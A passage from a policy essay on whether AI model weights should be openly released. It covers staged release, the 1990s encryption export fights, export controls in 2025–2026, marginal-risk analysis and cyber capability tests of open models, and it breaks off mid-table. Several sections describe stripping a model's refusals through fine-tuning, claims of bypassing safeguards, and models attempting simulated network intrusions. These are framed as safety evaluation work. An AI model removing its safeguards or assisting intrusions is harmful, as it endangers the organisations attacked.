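Better records would help. CISA recommended that sites hosting models adopt the security principles it had helped write for software repositories, and that AI tool developers start tracing what each model contains. If Hugging Face knew which models were derived from a flawed one, it could warn their publishers, but not a company that had fine-tuned a private copy.

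Open weights do have one advantage here, which is that a fix doesn't have to come from the developer. If the developer of a closed model ignores a report, its customers can do little except complain or leave. An organisation with its own copy of the weights can add a filter itself, and an outsider can publish a repaired version of a model that its developer has abandoned.

All of this assumes that the operator wants the flaw fixed, unlike someone who uses a model to write malware.

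### Staged release as a substitute

A developer could also delay the release itself. OpenAI did this with GPT-2, publishing smaller versions first while it watched for misuse. This only loosely resembles coordinated disclosure, because a software embargo normally ends when the patch is ready. There was no patch for GPT-2's ability to write convincing text, so there was no obvious date to end the delay.

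Two master's students at Brown University soon replicated GPT-2 and published their version. They wanted to show that holding back the weights was futile because a malicious person could do the same. One of them, Aaron Gokaslan, told Shevlane and Dafoe that software researchers often wait only about a month before publishing, whereas OpenAI was waiting several months. Shevlane and Dafoe replied to this kind of argument that people who misuse AI vary widely in skill, so a delay can stop some of them even if it doesn't affect the most capable.

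The more serious objection is that staged release only delays publication and cannot reverse it. A developer that discovers a danger after the last stage is in the same position as if it had published everything on the first day. The weights can also leak during an early stage, as Meta's LLaMA weights did. The benefit therefore depends on what people do with the extra time, and on whether the developer is willing to cancel the next stage.

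Delaying the release of a model's weights would probably be most useful in cybersecurity. A developer could first let defenders use the model through its own servers, as Anthropic does in Project Glasswing, and publish the weights once they had found and patched flaws in important software. This would restore the purpose of an embargo, because the patches would be for ordinary programs. But the delay might have to be long, because maintainers have been slow to patch the flaws that Anthropic reports. After only a few months, many flaws would still be unpatched when attackers got the model.

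## Do the crypto wars show that restricting model weights would fail?

The students who replicated GPT-2 thought holding back its weights was futile. Many advocates of open weights think the same about restrictions in general, and their favourite evidence is the US government's attempt to control encryption in the 1990s. That history suggests that a government can't contain software that is cheap to write and already public, but it is weaker evidence about a model that costs millions of dollars to train and has never left its developer's servers.

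### How the United States loosened its encryption rules

In the early 1990s, US law classed strong encryption as a munition, so exporting it required a licence from the State Department. Americans could use any encryption they liked within the country. The strength of a cipher depends partly on the length of its key, because each extra bit doubles the number of keys an attacker has to try. The government readily approved mass-market products for export only if their keys were 40 bits or shorter. In August 1995 a French researcher broke a 40-bit message from Netscape's web browser in about eight days, using spare time on other people's computers.

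Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, released PGP in 1991, with keys of at least 128 bits. It soon spread over the internet and was being used abroad. Federal prosecutors began investigating him in 1993 for possible export violations and dropped the case in January 1996 without charging him. By then MIT Press had published PGP's source code as a book, because the government did not treat printed pages like disks. Volunteers in Europe later scanned the printed code of a newer version and rebuilt the program from it.

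The failure of the Clipper chip is a warning about building police access into products, and has little to do with whether governments can restrict publication. In April 1993 the White House proposed the chip, which would encrypt phone calls but let the police listen in. Two government agencies would each hold half of every chip's key, and investigators with legal authority could get both halves. Manufacturers did not have to use the chip, and few customers wanted it. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, showed that users could block the police access and keep the encryption. The government had largely given up on Clipper by 1996.

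The export rules loosened in stages:

| Date | What the government allowed | What it still restricted |
|---|---|---|
| Late 1996 | Exports of 56-bit products, if the company promised to build in a way for authorities to recover keys. The Commerce Department took over most licensing from the State Department. | Most stronger products |
| December 1998 | Exports of 56-bit products without that promise, and stronger ones for banks, insurers and some other businesses | Strong products for most other foreign customers |
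| January 2000 | Exports of retail products with keys of any length after a one-time review, and publication of source code online after notifying the government | Exports to embargoed countries, and some sales to foreign governments |

The U.S. government gave up most of its controls on encryption over several years, but it kept some. Encryption is still on the Commerce Department's control list, companies have to submit some products for review before exporting them, and sanctions still apply. In 2021 the department stopped requiring notice from people who publish encryption source code, unless the code uses non-standard cryptography.

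### Castro's practical argument

In a comment to NTIA on 27 March 2024, Castro (2024), director of the Center for Data Innovation, a Washington think tank, urged policymakers to learn from the fight over encryption. He used the story of the encryption program PGP to argue that restrictions on encryption were "impractical" because limiting lawful distribution "had no impact on bad actors getting access to the technology". He also called them "counterproductive" because they would keep Americans from securing their own data and stop US companies from building strong encryption into their products.

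Castro saw a similar situation with AI models. He recommended measures against specific harms, as close as possible to where they occur. His example was the bank robber John Dillinger, who was famous for his getaway cars. The government responded by changing how it fought crime rather than banning cars. Castro added that the United States could do little about open models developed and released abroad.

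The two lessons are independent, since a restriction's effectiveness doesn't determine how much harm it causes. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) combined them again two years later, calling on policymakers to abandon export controls that don't achieve their aims and cause serious unintended harm.

Castro's claim of "no impact" is too strong. The export rules did not stop determined people, including criminals, from getting PGP. But they affected a great many others, because most people use whatever comes with their software, and for much of the 1990s foreign users of American browsers got a version with weak encryption. The only source Castro cited for his account of the encryption debate was an earlier article of his own.

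PGP was already circulating abroad when prosecutors opened their investigation, so its closest parallel is a model whose weights are already public, not one that its developer still controls.

### Four ways in which a model differs from a cipher

Model weights are as easy to copy as any other file, but they are much harder to produce independently than encryption software. One good programmer can write a strong encryption program from published papers. In the mid-1990s, protesters wore T-shirts printed with a few lines of working code for RSA, a well-known encryption method. By contrast, DeepSeek put the computing cost of the final training run for V3, the model underlying R1, at about $5.6 million, excluding research, earlier experiments and staff.

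Because large models are expensive to train, restricting their weights could keep them from developers who can't train their own. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS) told NTIA that US limits on chip exports were making it harder for China to train large models, and that open weights "effectively circumvent these controls", according to Export Compliance Daily's *Commerce Hears Arguments Favoring and Against Export Controls on AI Models*. Chinese laboratories could download models that they might lack the means to train. Distillation weakens this argument because a company can train a model on another model's outputs without having its weights, though it still needs access to the original and has to do the training.

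Far fewer organisations can produce a capable model than could produce good encryption. In June 1999 a survey led by Lance Hoffman of George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States. Developers of the most capable models need thousands of advanced chips, which only a few companies make. Encryption ran on ordinary computers, so the government could not limit who wrote it by controlling the supply of chips.

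Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints. In November 2026 the Commerce Department tightened control of one of them, the supply of advanced chips. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), exporters need a licence to send these chips to overseas data centres that remotely supply a lot of computing power to companies based in China and certain other countries. The rule could reduce the number of companies able to train a model, but it doesn't stop anyone from sharing a finished one. Such limits are also hard to maintain, since a company that can't import chips may be able to rent them elsewhere. An article in Just Security argued that export controls can buy time but can no longer determine which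 country leads in AI.

Encryption mainly protects its user. It can hide a criminal's messages from the police, and ransomware gangs use it to lock their victims' files, but it doesn't help anyone find a way into a hospital's network. A capable model can help both the hospital and an attacker find flaws in the hospital's systems. When the government weakened encryption, it was almost certain to make lawful users less secure. Restricting weights could make them more or less secure, depending on whether attackers or defenders would have gained more from the model.

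People who can't download a model can often use a closed one instead, whereas many foreigners in the 1990s were left with weak encryption. But a closed model is an imperfect substitute, as Hugging Face found when it tried to analyse the attack on its systems. Castro's second lesson therefore still partly applies, although restricting model weights does less direct harm than restricting encryption did.

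His argument is strongest on availability abroad. The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT) looked at the open models with more than 35 billion parameters on a Hugging Face leaderboard in March 2024. The only American one was Llama 2, and the others came from China, the United Arab Emirates and France. CDT concluded that heavy-handed export restrictions were unlikely to achieve their goals. However, one of its examples of a foreign model that China could get "regardless of US policy" was Stable Beluga, from England, a fine-tuned version of Meta's Llama that would not have existed if Meta had kept Llama's weights private.

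CDT's conclusion became more persuasive over the next two years, as DeepSeek and then Moonshot released stronger models. Lawfare, which covers law and national security, reported that the Chinese company Z.ai openly released GLM-5.2 in June 2026, the day after the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreigners. The Japanese company Sakana advertised a model with "frontier capability without the risk of export controls". No American rule could have recalled the Chinese weights, which an attacker could download as easily as Hugging Face did.

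The foreign supply of open models is less certain than that of encryption was, though. Programmers in the 1990s needed only published mathematics and a computer to write encryption software. Chinese developers still depend partly on advanced chips and, if the White House is right about how Moonshot built Kimi K3, on the outputs of American models. The best open models also come from a few companies, which could keep their next weights private by choice or on the Chinese government's orders.

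For now, restricting American weights would do little to keep attackers from getting a model as good as the best Chinese one, but it could keep them from getting a better one. In 2024, CNAS suggested encouraging the spread of models near or slightly ahead of their Chinese equivalents and discouraging the spread of the most advanced American ones. Officials would have to judge the gap between American and Chinese models correctly and revise the policy each time the gap changed.

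### The weak encryption that outlived the rules

Critics of open weights have said little about the harm the encryption controls caused. To sell software abroad, American companies built "export-grade" encryption into their browsers and servers alongside the strong kind. They had little need for it after January 2000, but many programs kept supporting it.

Fifteen years later, researchers found two ways to exploit this. One, called FREAK and announced in March 2015, let an attacker who could intercept a connection trick the browser and the server into using an export-grade key. The attacker could then break the key in under eight hours with about $100 of rented computing power, and read or alter the traffic. More than a third of web servers with trusted certificates were initially vulnerable, as were Apple's and Google's browsers.

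Logjam, which researchers announced that May, exploited another export-grade option. Most of the vulnerable servers used one of two prime numbers. After about a week of preparation for each prime, an attacker could break individual connections in about a minute. About 8% of the million most popular websites were open to the attack. The people at risk included Americans, whom the export rules were never meant to restrict.

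Castro did not mention either attack, though they support his second lesson better than anything he cited. But they are evidence against making companies ship weak products, and a developer that keeps its weights private hasn't shipped anything weak. The closest parallel would be a rule that let companies publish models only after removing some ability, such as finding software flaws. Defenders who relied on such a model might miss flaws that attackers with a better one could find, and might keep using it long after the rule ended.

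### Bernstein and the free-speech argument

Some advocates also use the crypto wars to argue that restricting weights would violate the First Amendment, which protects free speech in the US. This argument is about whether a restriction would be legal, which doesn't determine whether it would work.

The argument starts with Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley who wrote an encryption program called Snuffle. The State Department refused him permission to publish the source code and a paper about it. He sued in February 1995, and Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* records what followed:

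- **April 1996.** Judge Marilyn Patel held that source code was speech.
- **December 1996.** She ruled that the State Department's licensing system was an unconstitutional prior restraint, meaning a requirement to get official permission before speaking.
- **August 1997.** She ruled against the Commerce Department's new rules too and ordered the government not to enforce them, but soon suspended her order while it appealed.
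- **May 1999.** A panel of the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, agreed with her.
- **September 1999.** The court withdrew the panel's opinion so that a larger group of judges could rehear the case.
- **April 2000.** The government had loosened its rules before the rehearing, and the court sent the case back to Patel.
- **July 2003.** Bernstein had argued that the new rules were still too burdensome. Patel ruled against him because he lacked standing, the legal right to bring the challenge.

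Bernstein won several rulings, but no final judgment struck down the export controls. The panel that favoured him split two to one. IT Law Wiki's *Bernstein v. Dept. of Justice* quotes Judge Myron Bright, who voted for Bernstein but recognised "the validity" of the dissenting judge's view that source code also controls computers and isn't protected in that role. Bright thought the Supreme Court might need to review the case.

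Other courts still used the reasoning of the withdrawn *Bernstein* opinion. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. It then sent the case back to a lower court to consider the new export rules. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the Second Circuit accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs was speech but still upheld an order against distributing it. G.S. Hans, a law professor at Cornell, told NTIA that export rules for weights would "almost certainly" face a challenge based on *Bernstein*, which could be a serious obstacle. Hans acknowledged that the court had withdrawn the opinion.

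CDT was less clear about this. It quoted the withdrawn opinion at length and mentioned the withdrawal only in a footnote. It wrote that a lack of procedural safeguards had been "the final nail in the coffin" for the licensing system. In fact the government kept enforcing its rules throughout the appeal and then changed them itself.

CDT was more careful about weights, accepting that their unreadability might matter because the earlier courts had stressed that programmers can read source code. But it argued that weights may be more expressive than encryption software, because they reflect a vast amount of human language and images and people use them to produce writing, art and research. The Abundance Institute likewise told NTIA in its *Public Interest Comment* (2024) that the First Amendment limits the government's power to restrict the publication and use of open models.

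Alan Rozenshtein, who wrote about open models with Nobel and Sharma, replied a week later in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* (2024). He argued that "code is speech" had always been a misreading, and that Bernstein meant only that something can be both code and speech. The Ninth Circuit panel had protected source code because people use it to explain ideas to one another, and had declined to rule on object code, the ones and zeros that a computer runs. Weights are instructions for a machine, he argued, and even an expert can't understand them without running the model or doing sophisticated analysis.

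Rozenshtein also borrowed the law professor Orin Kerr's argument that if conveying information about itself were enough to make something speech, nearly everything would be speech. A padlock can show someone how it works, and a bank robbery can show someone how to rob a bank. Rozenshtein allowed some exceptions, such as distributing weights to protest against regulation. He also thought people might have a right to use AI models, but pointed out that most people don't need the weights to do so. He supported open models as a matter of policy.

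CDT had cited *Corley* for the view that object code can be expressive too. The judges in that case wrote that a novel in ones and zeros would have the same protection as one in English. This weakens Rozenshtein's argument from readability, although such a novel contains an author's own words, and nobody composed a model's weights to say something. Muffett, in a blog post whose title combined Rozenshtein's with the word "Poppycock", predicted that people would print weights on T-shirts by 2026, as they once had with RSA. At four characters per parameter and 2,000 characters per shirt, even a small model with seven billion parameters would fill 14 million shirts.

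Other writers took intermediate positions. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* argued that a model's outputs are not messages from one human to another, but did not claim that weights have no First Amendment protection. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, wanted lawyers to find cases showing that creating, distributing and using advanced AI is protected expression. But thezvi's *The Once And Future Fable #5* quotes him as saying they had to get past "'code is speech' copium".

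Rozenshtein's argument about *Bernstein* is the stronger one, because that opinion relied so heavily on programmers reading source code. The wider question of whether weights are speech is still open. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, thought the answer unclear and recommended building First Amendment protections into any licensing system regardless. CDT had listed possible protections: clear criteria, deadlines for decisions and quick review by a court. Even if weights are speech, *Corley* shows that a court may allow the government to restrict them.

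### Export controls on weights, 2025 and 2026

Under US export law, software that anyone can get and pass on without restriction generally counts as "published" and is exempt from export controls. In 2024, Microsoft asked NTIA to define open models the same way, so that developers wouldn't accidentally become subject to those controls.

The Biden administration kept the exemption in January 2025, when it put model weights on the control list for the first time. Its Framework for AI Diffusion, which mainly regulated chips, created an entry called 4E091 for the weights of closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ calculations. As *The Open-Weight Paradox* explains, published weights were exempt. Closed models less capable than the best open one were also exempt, so any strong open release, from anywhere, could have narrowed the controls.

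This looks much like Castro's practical argument written into regulation, since officials tried to control only what had not yet spread. Tech Policy Press's *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic’s Mythos But Major Questions Remain* gives the same reason for the exemption, that nobody can contain weights once they are public. Politics may also have played a part, as an article in Just Security links the exemption to the backlash against a California AI safety bill. The same article argues that controls on open models would be "porous and ineffective".

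The controls on weights were never tested in practice. In May 2025, days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the diffusion rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security formally repealed it in the chip regulation of November 2026, stating that the rule had "never been enforced".

In the meantime, the government did use export controls against closed models. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to its two most powerful models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including access by its own foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't reliably sort users by nationality, so it switched both models off. Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) described this as the first time the government had enforced export controls on access to an AI model. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to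 the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* called the breadth of the order unprecedented.

The department probably relied on its power to tell a company privately that it needs a licence, a requirement that takes effect immediately and without public comment. Rozenshtein thought weights were the "cleanest fit" for export law, because they are the technology itself. But Anthropic's weights never left its servers, so a control on weights alone would have affected only its foreign employees. To reach customers, the government had to treat using a model over the internet as an export. That reading of the law was doubtful enough that the House of Representatives had passed a bill in January to extend the law to remote access. An essay on Harvard Law Review's blog also found existing export law a strained fit.

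The two sides disagreed about the danger. David Sacks said someone had shown how to get around Fable's safeguards and make a cyber weapon work. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the method "essentially consists of asking the model to read a specific codebase" and fix its flaws. Anthropic said that defenders do this every day and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do it too. Anthropic, which keeps its own weights private, was relying on a version of Castro's first lesson, that a restriction achieves little if people can get the same thing elsewhere.

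Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) reports that the government allowed a restricted release of Mythos 5 on 26 June and lifted the order four days later. The order had blocked access in a way that would have been impossible with PGP in 1993, because a single company could cut off every user within hours. But it also cut off American customers and the staff of foreign cyber defence organisations, the kind of drawback Castro had warned about.

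The same order would have been useless against GLM-5.2. Tech Policy Press' *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* reports that by July, some officials were suggesting export controls and other restrictions on Chinese open models in response to the alleged distillation of American ones. Export controls could make it harder for Chinese companies to get the chips for their next model, but they are poorly suited to stopping Americans from downloading the current one, because those weights are coming into the country.

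## How did marginal-risk analyses use the software record?

In March 2024, Castro told NTIA that restrictions had not kept encryption from criminals. Researchers had just published a more careful version of the same idea, asking how much danger an open model adds to what people can already do with other tools. This added danger is called marginal risk, a concept NTIA adopted later that year. The researchers took their method from computer security, along with much of the evidence for their view that open models added little to the risk of cyberattacks.

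### Six steps from threat modelling

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, adapted their method from threat modelling. Security engineers use it to work out who might attack a system, how they would do it and what already stands in their way. Most of the 25 authors were academics, but some worked for organisations that publish or promote open models, including Meta, Hugging Face and EleutherAI. They proposed six steps for assessing any kind of misuse:

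1. **Threat identification.** Name the misuse, explain how someone would carry it out, and say who that person is. A lone hacker has different methods and resources from a government.
2. **Existing risk.** Find out how much of this harm occurs without open models.
3. **Existing defences.** Describe what already limits the harm, such as spam filters or criminal law.
4. **Evidence of marginal risk.** Show what open models add, given the existing risk and defences.
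5. **Ease of defence.** Consider how people could respond to the added risk, including by using AI themselves.
6. **Uncertainty and assumptions.** State what the conclusion depends on.

Phishing shows why the middle steps matter. An open model can write a convincing email asking for someone's password, but filters in email services and operating systems look for phishing whether a person or a machine wrote it. A study showing only that the model can write such an email has completed the first step but hasn't shown that anyone is in more danger.

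Kapoor and colleagues reviewed seven earlier studies, each on a different kind of misuse, and found six incomplete. The exception was a 2023 study of computer-generated child sexual abuse images. In it, Thiel and colleagues found that such images made up less than 1% of the total on forums where people share abuse material, traced most of them to the open model Stable Diffusion, and discussed why each possible defence might fall short.

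For cybersecurity, the reviewers chose the 2023 report by Seger and colleagues and found that it skipped three of the steps. It did not say how common malware attacks already were, give evidence that open models had contributed to any, or state its main assumptions about cyberattacks. It also did not compare an open model with a web search or a jailbroken closed model. This description is fair, though the report was mainly about future models, which could not yet have caused any incidents.

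Kapoor and colleagues stressed that an incomplete study is not necessarily wrong, but it can't show by itself that open models have increased the risk. By the same reasoning, six incomplete studies can't show that the risk is low.

### Fuzzers, Metasploit and the cyber table

Kapoor and colleagues then applied the six steps to two kinds of misuse. One was automated vulnerability detection, in which an attacker uses a model to search software for flaws.

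They pointed out that attackers had been automating the search for vulnerabilities for years. Fuzzers, which test programs with unexpected inputs as OSS-Fuzz does, have long helped people find them. Metasploit, a free toolkit for testing whether a system can withstand an attack, helps both attackers and defenders. Attackers also have the advantage Anderson described of needing only one flaw. Defenders respond by running the same tools first, paying outsiders to report flaws, and building several layers of protection so that one flaw isn't enough to get in.

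As of early 2024, Kapoor and colleagues knew of no evidence that a malicious user had successfully automated vulnerability detection with an open model. People were advertising such tools on the dark web, but it was unclear whether the tools used open models.

They also doubted that closed models were much safer in this respect. They gave ChatGPT and Llama 2 the same code, which contained a recently discovered flaw, and asked each what was wrong with it. Both found the flaw. A developer monitoring a closed model's use would see only a request to check some code, which a defender would also send. The US government and Anthropic had the same disagreement two years later over Fable's safeguards.

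Kapoor and colleagues concluded that the marginal risk was low and thought it would be fairly easy to defend against. Language models had already helped the fuzzing service OSS-Fuzz test more code, and Google was using them to explain what suspicious files do. Defenders also have better access to their own systems than attackers do, so they gain more from analysing large amounts of data quickly.

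Kapoor and colleagues stated the three assumptions on which this conclusion depends: defenders will continue to have better access to the best tools, they will invest in using them, and more capable models will not drastically change the balance between attack and defence. The conclusion covers only the search for flaws. Kapoor and colleagues said that writing malware needs a separate analysis, and complained that people often lump different cyber threats together.

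### Why fake sexual images came out differently

The same six steps gave a much worse result for non-consensual intimate imagery, meaning sexual images of real people altered or generated without their permission. Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk considerable and cited several real incidents. People had used Photoshop to make such images for years, and one bot on the messaging service Telegram had produced more than 100,000 sexualised images of women. But open image models made it much easier. Someone can fine-tune a model to depict a particular person and share it, and then people with no technical skill can use it on an ordinary laptop or phone.

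They saw no way to stop the spread of the general models, which were already on people's computers. They recommended acting against versions built specifically to make these images and against the websites that distribute them.

Older tools therefore don't guarantee a low marginal risk, even by the method's own standards. Cybersecurity differs from other kinds of misuse because the potential victim can use the same tool as the attacker. A company can search its own software for flaws before a criminal does, but an image generator doesn't protect the person in the picture. Advocates who generalise from software to every kind of misuse miss this difference.

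### What the security world thinks of dual-use tools

CISA's staff relied on the same precedent in their July 2024 article. Dual-use security tools, such as Metasploit, serve both defenders and attackers. CISA acknowledged a "decades-long debate" over whether to publish such tools, but said security professionals generally agreed that publication helps defenders more than it harms them. It added that attackers will often get the tools anyway. CISA concluded that society can benefit from dual-use open models too.

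CISA cited no survey or other source for the consensus, and even a real consensus would show only what experts believe. The people who claimed there was a consensus led the agency's work on open-source security, so they knew the field well, but they also spent much of their time among people who favour openness.

Some evidence supports openness in software security, such as the bugs that OSS-Fuzz finds. Small organisations can test their own networks with free tools that they could never afford to write. The benefits are also easy to underestimate, because nobody can count the break-ins that a scan prevented.

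The worms that Culp complained about and the research on full disclosure suggest that publication also helps attackers. Mimikatz, a free program that extracts passwords from the memory of Windows computers, has helped both defenders and attackers. The French programmer Benjamin Delpy released it in 2011 to demonstrate a weakness that Microsoft had played down. Security testers use it routinely, and Microsoft later made Windows harder to attack in this way. But NotPetya, malware that spread from Ukraine to companies around the world in 2017, used a modified version of Mimikatz to get from one computer to the next.

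The precedent also fits some uses of a model better than others. Metasploit mainly packages attacks on known flaws, so an organisation that keeps its software updated is fairly safe from them. A fuzzer can find new flaws, but it produces crashes, and a skilled person then has to work out whether an attacker could exploit them. A sufficiently capable model can both find a flaw and work out whether it is exploitable. That would help malicious people who lack this skill, the group that Shevlane and Dafoe thought gains most from publication.

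CISA's remark that attackers will get the tools anyway is a claim about marginal risk. It compares publication with a world in which attackers already have something similar, so it is sound only to the extent that they do.

### How the baseline changes the answer

Marginal risk is relative to a baseline, and people can choose from several. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, lists human performance, the technology of an earlier year and a company's own previous model, among others. Kapoor and colleagues mentioned closed models and older technologies such as web search, and allowed for "other relevant reference points".

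To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that criminals who have only search engines and older hacking tools break into 100 small companies a year. Closed models, despite their safeguards, raise this to 130. The best open model so far raises it to 145. A developer now wants to publish a better one, which would raise it to 150.

| What criminals have in the baseline | Break-ins without the new model | Break-ins with it | Marginal risk |
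|---|---|---|---|
| Web search and older tools | 100 | 150 | 50 |
| Those tools and closed models | 130 | 150 | 20 |
| All of the above and the last open model | 145 | 150 | 5 |

All three are correct answers to different questions. The figure of 50 measures everything AI has added, while 5 measures what this developer's decision would change and is the right figure for deciding whether keeping this model private would help.

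Small increases in risk add up when every developer measures from the latest baseline. Suppose they all follow a rule that each release may add at most five break-ins to the current total. After ten more releases of this size, criminals break into 200 companies a year, twice as many as before AI.

Better defences could prevent this. If companies improved their security enough between releases to stop five break-ins, the total would stay at 150 however many models came out. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an expert assessment backed by about 30 governments, said that greater resilience could keep marginal risk low even as models improve. But the rule doesn't make anyone improve their security.

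Developers can also make an increase look small by expressing it as a percentage. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommended stating marginal risk in absolute numbers, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is much worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

### Critics of the method

The *International AI Safety Report* warned that small increases in risk can add up unnoticed, like water slowly heating around a frog. It proposed setting a tolerable level of risk before measuring what each release adds. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still presented marginal risk as one way to assess open models and repeated the warning that small increases can add up.

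Other critics objected to particular baselines. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) said that developers of open models should never justify a release by comparing it only with their previous one, a practice it called "a slippery slope". A company can withdraw a closed model if it discovers it has gone too far, but it cannot undo any of a series of open releases.

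Marginal-risk analysis creates a further problem when companies compare themselves with competitors. GovAI considered the approach generally sensible, but found that some developers' safety policies let them weaken their precautions if a competitor had released a similar model with weaker ones. Google DeepMind's policy allowed such comparisons, and *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) lowered the company's score partly for that reason. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* had warned that each company might then behave recklessly because it expects the others to. A forum post titled *marginal risk is bs* called the concept "yet another excuse to keep building dangerous AI systems".

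Most of this criticism is about how companies later used the idea. Kapoor and colleagues defined marginal risk relative to closed models and older technology, which don't become more dangerous each time somebody publishes weights. But they left the choice of baseline open, and *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* found that developers were inconsistent about whether they compared a new model with a world without modern AI or with the riskiest models already available. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) contrasted this with older safety-critical industries, most of which check whether the risk left after precautions meets a fixed standard.

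A marginal-risk analysis can report its result against more than one baseline. A developer could compare its model with the last open one to see whether withholding it would achieve anything, and with a fixed year to see how far total risk has risen. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) shows how the second comparison might work. It estimates the risk in specific scenarios, such as a ransomware attack on a small business, first assuming that no attacker uses AI and then that every attacker does. The difference is the contribution of AI as a whole, so an analyst would still have to separate out the contribution of open weights.

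Kapoor and colleagues acknowledged three limits of their method. It doesn't weigh the risks of a release against its benefits or against the downsides of not releasing, so it isn't enough to determine whether a developer should publish. It covers only known risks. It can show that several groups, such as model developers and social networks, need to act together, but it can't ensure that they do.

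They did not discuss who should bear the burden of proof, which may matter more than any of these. Evidence that criminals have used a model usually appears after its release, when nobody can withdraw it. The method therefore favours publishing if a lack of evidence counts as low risk, and waiting if developers must first show that the risk is low. Kapoor and colleagues leaned towards the first view, since they wanted governments to consider further intervention only after researchers had shown a significant marginal risk.

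### OpenAI's attempt to measure the worst case

Developers can get some evidence before release by attacking their own model, as OpenAI did in August 2025 before publishing the weights of gpt-oss. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tried to make the model as dangerous as a skilled attacker could. They assumed the attacker had a computing budget in the millions of dollars but couldn't train such a model from scratch.

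The researchers first trained the model to stop refusing requests, which brought refusals close to zero without harming its other abilities. For cybersecurity, they then trained it on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, in which a player breaks into a deliberately weak program to find a hidden piece of text. They gave it a browser and standard hacking tools, and tested it on harder challenges written for professionals.

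The extra training made little difference. The model did slightly better on the professional challenges, but the improvement was within the margin of error, and it scored below o3, one of OpenAI's closed models. In five simulated networks, no model succeeded without hints from the researchers. Most failures had general causes that had little to do with hacking, such as managing time badly or giving up on a promising approach too soon. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that OpenAI's safety advisers concluded the modified model did not reach the company's "High" level of cyber risk.

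Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional challenges. They thought needing so many attempts would deter an attacker who wants to stay unnoticed on a live network, but might be feasible for a well-funded attacker who can make them on a private computer, searching open-source code.

Wallace and colleagues' study of gpt-oss is a big improvement on anything Kapoor and colleagues could review, because it tested what an attacker could turn the model into. For biology, it compared gpt-oss with o3 and three Chinese open models, but for cybersecurity it used only o3, because Wallace and colleagues judged even the best available models to be well below the "High" level. The comparison with o3 is reasonable, since o3 refused only 0.7% of the cyber requests and attackers could have used it. But it doesn't show whether gpt-oss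 was better at hacking than existing open models.

They also warned that a series of open releases, each adding only a little risk, could together become dangerous, and advised developers to consider absolute risk as well.

### Open models' hacking ability in 2026

Open models improved quickly over the following year. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on a simulated company network called The Last Ones, where an attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), written with the US government's AI testing centre, compared the best open models of June and July 2026 with the leading American closed ones:

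| Test | GLM-5.2 (open, June) | Kimi K3 (open, July) | Leading US closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average step reached in The Last Ones | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| Full control of the target in 41 exploit-writing tasks | Not stated | 0 | 20 on average |

Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying. The simulated network had no staff watching for intruders and included a deliberate way in, so a real company with decent security would be harder to attack. Still, UK AISI and CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, poorly defended companies without human help once someone gave it access to their networks. The six-step difference between GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 also shows how much a single open release can add in about a month.

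Testers now measure the gap between open and closed models in months. In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that GLM-5.2 performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. In October, Epoch AI's research page *Open-weight models* put the gap at six to seven months for a newer model, GLM-5.3. Epoch used different tests, so this doesn't mean the gap had grown.

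Open models were also cheaper to use. A long attempt at The Last Ones cost AISI about $85 with Anthropic's Opus models, but an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro, based on the developers' advertised prices. DeepSeek's model occasionally refused a task, and the testers asked again. Someone who wants to avoid all monitoring would have to run the model privately, which is harder. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) note in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that the largest open models take so much computing power and expertise to run and fine-tune that the risk is concentrated among well-resourced attackers.

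### Kimi K3.1 Pro, measured three ways

Moonshot tried to limit this risk when it released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026. It removed material related to cyberattacks from the training data before publishing the weights. According to InternetUA's *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, the company said its aim was to avoid publishing weights that would extend the absolute limit of cyber capabilities. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the results of Moonshot's in-house test of exploiting real software flaws, on which the released model solved 81% of tasks:

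| Compared with | That model's score | Difference for Kimi K3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
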